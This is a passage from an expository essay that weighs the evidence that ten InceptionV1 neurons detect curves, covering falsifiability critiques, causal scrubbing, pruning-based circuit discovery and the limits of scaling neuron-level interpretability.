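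This arrangement resembles InceptionV1, where many shape neurons take input from the same edge and line detectors. The resemblance is partly due to architecture, because every neuron in a convolutional layer has access to the same earlier channels. The compact models also all derive from one large network, so some of their common filters could come from that network rather than from the brain.

The circuit that Cowley and colleagues examined most closely detects dots, not curves. They present it as a hypothesis about how V4 neurons select for dots, and physiologists can test it. A model that accurately predicts a neuron's responses may still compute them differently, just as a hand-written curve detector can respond like a trained one without having the same circuit.

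The same method could produce a compact model of a V4 neuron that prefers curves. Researchers could then check whether, in the model, smaller curves along the arc excite the neuron and curves facing the opposite way inhibit it, as in InceptionV1. If so, they could test for the inhibition directly by recording from V4 while adding an opposing curve to an image that already excites the neuron.

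## How the evidence fares against stricter tests

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the ten neurons detect curves. Each makes one rival explanation unlikely but leaves another open.

| Evidence | Rival explanation it counts against | Rival explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | The neuron fires for something that merely accompanies curves, such as clock faces | It behaves differently at ordinary activations |
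| Dataset examples | Curves excite it only in artificial images | It fires for something else in the same photographs |
| Synthetic examples | It fires for any edge or corner at the right orientation | It fires for a shape that nobody drew, or fails in cluttered photographs |
| Joint tuning | The ten neurons detect unrelated things | They all detect the same thing, but it is not a curve |
| Implementation | The network lacks the connections that curve detection needs | The many small weights give the neuron a second function |
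| Use | Later layers use the neuron for something unrelated to curves | The network would classify photographs just as well without it |
| Handwritten circuits | The main connections are not enough to detect curves | The trained neuron depends on other connections as well |

The essay offers these arguments as a general toolkit, and none is specific to curves. Dataset examples, synthetic examples and tuning curves are classic methods in visual neuroscience. Brian Wandell, a vision scientist, helped the group choose them by pressing it in 2019 about tuning curves and families of neurons. Olah and colleagues think the arguments together meet neuroscientists' standards of evidence.

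### How independent the seven arguments are

Seven arguments are much stronger evidence than one only if each could have failed independently of the others. Suppose each argument makes a rival explanation three times less likely relative to curve detection. Seven independent arguments would reduce the rival's odds by a factor of 3⁷, or 2,187. If the seven overlap so much that they amount to three independent arguments, the factor is only 27.

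The seven arguments overlap. Feature visualisation is one of them, but it also supplied the reference curve for sorting photographs and helped the group name the neurons before and after the curve detectors. An error in it could affect four of the seven. The hand-written network depends on the group's reading of the trained weights, and the group judged that network's success with the same kind of drawn curves it had used to test the original detectors.

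The tests with drawn curves and the incoming weights are the two most independent kinds of evidence. A drawing program can't cause positive weights to line up along an arc, and the weights explain some of the test results, such as the partial response to a single arm of an angle. The outgoing weights are further evidence, because training could have connected a curve detector to anything. Three or four independent lines of evidence seems a fair estimate.

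All seven arguments also lack a test that changes the trained network and measures the effect. Olah and colleagues call circuits "very much falsifiable" because anyone who understands one should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. The hand-written network does not test this because it uses weights set from scratch instead of edits to the trained ones.

### Falsifiable hypotheses

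*Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, which appeared seven months after *Zoom In*, argues that the field relies too much on intuition. Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to state hypotheses precisely enough that particular results would refute them. They warn that a striking picture makes people feel they understand, whether or not it is accurate, and that researchers who inspect pictures by eye can choose the ones that suit them. They also complain that researchers too rarely quantify the effects they report or run controlled experiments to test whether explanations help people.

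They cite work by Olah and others from 2017, 2018 and 2020 among studies whose claims rest solely on visualisation or other qualitative evidence. The curve study also includes tuning curves, responses in standard deviations and an estimate that curves account for 55% of one neuron's output, so that description doesn't fit it as a whole, though some of their criticisms do apply.

One stricter test concerns what happens when a result goes against a hypothesis. The OpenAI group kept its claim that the ten neurons together span all orientations even after finding the gaps between them. It also set no threshold before measuring the 55%, so it is hard to know whether 40% would have counted against curve detection.

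Leavitt and Morcos also discuss controls, describing experiments by Adebayo and colleagues on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Many of the methods produced nearly the same map after the experimenters reset all the network's weights, and a plain edge detector produced similar maps too. The attribution images for 3b:379 could have a milder form of this problem. Many mixed3a neurons detect lines and curves, so an image that represents their activity tends to contain lines and curves whatever the weights are. Repeating the procedure with shuffled weights would have shown whether the clock rims still stood out.

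Leavitt and Morcos also list three assumptions that people may make when they see pictures of single neurons: that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the neuron is representative of the network. The curve study thoroughly checked its pictures against other evidence. However, it did not measure what InceptionV1 loses without the curve neurons, and the researchers chose those neurons partly because they were easy to study.

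*Zoom In* offers a partial defence by comparing interpretability to a science that has not yet agreed on its objects or methods, and by pointing out that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result. Olah and colleagues would rather test small claims about circuits than score methods on a benchmark or in user studies. They accept the drawback that a claim about a circuit covers much less than one about the whole network.

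### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a stricter test. It uses an explanation of a network to identify changes that should make no difference to the network if the explanation is correct, then makes those changes and measures their effect.

The researcher supplies a graph G of the network's computation, a simpler graph I that represents the explanation, and a map from each node of I to a node of G. Two inputs are equivalent for a node of I if that node has the same value on both.

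Suppose a network takes in three numbers. According to a proposed explanation, part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and part D checks whether at least one of those checks succeeded. The third number and part C supposedly don't matter. For the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), part A should carry the same information, because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. The experimenter can therefore replace A's activation on one input with its activation on the other, but can't make the same swap for B, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. C's activation can come from any input.

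The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes such replacements throughout the network in a single run. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before. Redwood Research measures this as

recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

where each L is a loss, a measure of error. L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct labels, so an explanation that preserves nothing useful scores about 0%, and one that preserves the network's full performance scores 100%.

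The researchers tried this on a small language model that repeats earlier sequences of text. The usual simple explanation recovered only 35% of the performance, and they raised that to 86% by adding more paths for information. For a network that checks whether parentheses balance, their explanation scored 88% in a loose form and 72% in its most detailed form. A more detailed explanation permits more replacements, so it can fail in more ways.

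Causal scrubbing takes its replacement activations from real inputs because setting activations to zero, or to their average, can put the network in a state that never normally occurs. Zeroing the single curve detector 3b:379 is less of a problem because its activation is usually zero. But it would be very unusual for all ten detectors to be zero across a photograph of a clock, or to have a constant average value at every position. Using the detectors' activations from another photograph would avoid both problems.

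### What scrubbing a curve detector would involve

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* uses the curve study as an example of a result the method could express. It restates the result as an explanation of the correlation between how strongly a neuron fires and whether a curve's orientation is close to a reference angle.

This is narrower than the OpenAI group's claim because it leaves out radius, colour and the absence of a second function. Correlation is also a lenient measure, since even a much less selective copy of a neuron can correlate closely with the original. A stricter test would check whether scrubbing preserves the pre-activation itself on each image.

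For 3b:379, a test could go as follows.

1. Run a large set of photographs and drawings through InceptionV1, and record the activations in mixed3a and the pre-activation of 3b:379.
2. For the mixed3a neurons that the explanation calls unimportant, substitute their activations from another image chosen at random.
3. For each early curve and line neuron, use the orientation of the contour at each position to estimate its activation. Keep this estimate, and take the remainder (the real activation minus the estimate) from another image.
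4. Pass the mixture through the branch's real weights and compare the new pre-activation with the original.

Step 3 is necessary because causal scrubbing allows a swap only when the explanation gives exactly the same value for both inputs, and two photographs almost never contain contours at exactly the same angle. For quantities like angle, the appendix recommends splitting an activation into an estimate and a remainder. Step 4 has the advantage of including the bottleneck's ReLU, which the multiplied weights leave out.

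If z is the original pre-activation, z′ the scrubbed one and z″ the pre-activation on an unrelated image, a suitable score is

score = 1 − E[(z′ − z)²] / E[(z″ − z)²]

where E is an average over images. Step 2 on its own gives this score a simple meaning. Suppose that the important inputs contribute an amount with variance V_m, that the rest contribute an independent amount with variance V_r, and that the two simply add up. Replacing the rest produces an average squared error of 2V_r, and replacing everything produces 2(V_m + V_r), so

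score = V_m / (V_m + V_r)

This could help with the many small weights whose function Olah and colleagues don't know. In an invented example, 500 main weights have size 1 and 5,900 others have size 0.01. All inputs vary by one unit, and those with main weights vary independently, so V_m is 500. The score depends on how the inputs with small weights behave.

| Behaviour of the small inputs | V_r | Score |
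|---|---|---|
| They vary independently | 0.59 | 99.9% |
| They always push in the same direction | 3,481 | 13% |
| They vary independently, but all push together in one image in 10,000 | 0.94 | 99.8% |

The test would easily reveal a large second function that is constantly active, but would barely register an equally large one that is rarely active. A high score would therefore be good evidence that the explanation covers the neuron's usual behaviour, but weak evidence that the neuron has no other function. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary refine a hypothesis in whatever way changes the result most. Here, an adversary could search for images in which the supposedly unimportant inputs contribute most.

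The results of causal scrubbing also depend on the choice of images. The method can't distinguish features that always occur together, so if every curve in the images belonged to a clock, it could not tell curve detectors from clock detectors. It can also miss inhibition. If the images contained only matching curves, the negative weights from opposing early curves would seem only to lower the response slightly, so the set has to include drawings and photographs of opposing curves.

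Interpretability researchers regard scrubbing the curve circuit as a hard open problem, mainly because controlled images are difficult to make. A researcher can replace one name in a sentence without changing any other word, but rotating a curve in a photograph also changes the shading and background next to it. Drawings avoid this problem, but they lack the clutter in which the unexplained weights may matter most. To find circuits in vision transformers, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) pairs each photograph with a version that lacks the evidence for an object, while trying to avoid unnatural artifacts. A similar procedure might remove or straighten a single curve.

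Nobody appears to have published a causal scrubbing test of the ten curve detectors.

### Letting a computer choose the connections

Some researchers have automated the choice of connections rather than making it by hand. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* followed the example of the OpenAI circuits, but questioned the basis for choosing the few connections shown in a hand-drawn diagram and how much of a neuron's behaviour they preserve.

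Its method scores each kernel, the grid of weights that connects one channel to another. The most successful score multiplies the kernel's output a by the effect that a small change in this output would have on the chosen neuron f, and averages the size of the result over positions and images:

S = average of |a · ∂f/∂a|

The researchers tested 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of several networks, including InceptionV1. For each neuron, they kept the highest-scoring kernels, removed the others, and measured how well its responses to 2,000 photographs correlated with its original responses. Choosing kernels by this kind of score preserved the responses better than keeping the largest weights did.

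In AlexNet, a circuit with 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading to one neuron still produced responses highly correlated with the neuron's original ones. The small circuit mostly detected a magenta dot right of centre, although the neuron's feature visualisation suggested something far more complicated.

The same method can test for a second function. One AlexNet neuron responded to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The researchers extracted one circuit that preserved its response to the terriers and another that preserved its response to the cylinders. Each circuit lost the response to the other category while it still kept its own. When they split the images at random instead, the two circuits were nearly the same. One could run the same comparison on 3b:379, using clear curves as one group and the images that Nick Cammarata labelled "unrelated" as the other. If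 the "unrelated" images contain faint curves, the neuron's responses to both groups should depend on the same connections. The paper reports no results for the ten curve detectors.

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, tested their search on a circuit that the OpenAI group had found by hand, which consists of the car detector in mixed4c and its inputs for wheels, windows and car bodies. Their method scores pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers by activation and influence, then revises its selection of neurons until the selection stops changing. Given 100 photographs of cars, it recovered all four neurons and found others that also respond to cars. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes this method as an extension of the OpenAI group's approach.

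A second experiment gave less support to choosing connections by weight. Rajaram and colleagues retrained InceptionV1 on pictures that each combined two objects, such as a sports car and a loafer, then cut the circuits for single objects. Cutting circuits of the neurons with the largest weights had a negligible effect on accuracy, as did cutting randomly chosen neurons, but cutting the circuits their own method found had a large effect. After they cut the sports-car circuit, the network gave roughly equal probability to every category that included a loafer.

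This experiment doesn't refute the curve circuit, because it used the last three layers of a retrained network, and the curve account depends on the pattern of the weights as well as their size. But a large weight has no effect while its input is inactive. Ranking the inputs to 3b:379 by their average contribution over many photographs would be an easy way to check whether the group's "primary story" includes the inputs that matter most in practice.

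*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) argues that standard interpretability tools are poorly suited to studying inhibition, because the ReLU treats excitation and inhibition differently. The paper studies images that strongly excite and inhibit a feature at the same time, and splits each image into the parts responsible for each effect. This method would be useful for studying curve detectors, since inhibition from opposing curves is central to the account of how they work, and the group's attribution images mix excitation with inhibition. However, interference between features in superposition can also produce simultaneous excitation and inhibition.

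### Ten clean neurons and months of work

The OpenAI group deliberately chose a favourable case. This does not weaken the claim that a trained network can contain an understandable neuron, because one good example is enough to establish it, and it is sensible to look for one where the work is easiest.

*Zoom In* claims that understandable neurons, or combinations of neurons, are the typical case. It bases this on thousands of hours of studying neurons rather than on a random sample. The ten curve detectors are unusually clean, so studying them can't show what is typical, however thorough the work.

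The problem is harder to fix because studying this one family took the group months. If each family of ten neurons took three months, one team would need 250 years to study the 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1.

The group replies that most of this work is unnecessary for understanding what a neuron basically does. It understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and found the same for neuron families at other depths. Such a glance takes seconds with OpenAI Microscope, a website with feature visualisations and example photographs for each neuron. The group spent the months of work on details and new methods, many of which apply to other neurons. It thinks a complete investigation would fill a book.

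The first impression of the curve detectors was largely right, which is some evidence for the reply, but a first impression was especially likely to be right in this case. Elsewhere, first impressions have been less reliable. Neuron 4a:406 looks like a curve detector with odd extra responses until one sees the cups and pans. The AlexNet neuron that mostly detects a magenta dot looked much more complicated than it was. First impressions are also least useful for judging purity, the claim that required the most evidence even for the curve detectors.

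Researchers could test how reliable a quick look is by picking 50 neurons at random from InceptionV1, writing down what each seems to detect after a minute's inspection, and then checking the descriptions against new images, the weights and ablation. The share of descriptions that held up would measure that reliability. Researchers would also learn far more about the typical neuron this way than from another month of studying curve detectors.

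### From small circuits to larger models

Automation has reduced the labour, but usually by studying larger parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls manual circuit analysis powerful but highly time-consuming, and describes a program, ACDC, as an alternative. ACDC starts at a network's output and works back towards the input. At each connection, it replaces the normal activation with one from a corrupted input, and removes the connections the task doesn't need. It has rediscovered circuits people had found by hand in language models. *CircuitKIT* (2026) combines thirteen such search algorithms in a software library, with six kinds of diagnostic for checking the results.

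The nodes in these circuits are typically attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, or whole layers of neurons. *Seeing Through Circuits* similarly looks for a set of connections between a vision transformer's components that is sufficient for a task such as recognising a category. The curve study aimed to explain how individual neurons compute their responses from their inputs. These circuits show only which parts of a model matter for a task, so finding them is little evidence that neuron-by-neuron explanation carries over to larger models.

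A researcher who helped develop causal scrubbing later commented that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and that low scores had led the team to abandon interpretability. The same discussion includes doubts about what the scores mean and a reply that the method had worked reasonably well on several very small models. InceptionV1 is not a toy, so its curve circuit might be a counterexample, but there is no way to tell without a score for it.

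The researcher recommended instead judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Rajaram and colleagues provide an example with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Words in a picture can mislead CLIP, as when the name of the wrong colour appears over a traffic light. Removing a circuit for reading text raised CLIP's accuracy on such pictures from 3% to 87%. An explanation can pass this kind of test and still be incomplete, since it only has to identify the right part to remove.

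*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews what the field might work on next. Its many co-authors include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, so the field's critics are not the only ones who think basic problems remain open.

The curve circuit is small enough that size does not prevent stricter tests. A search over the 6,400 effective weights between mixed3a and 3b:379 would be tiny by current standards, and most of the software for it exists. These tests have not been done, probably more because most interpretability researchers now study language models than because of any technical difficulty.
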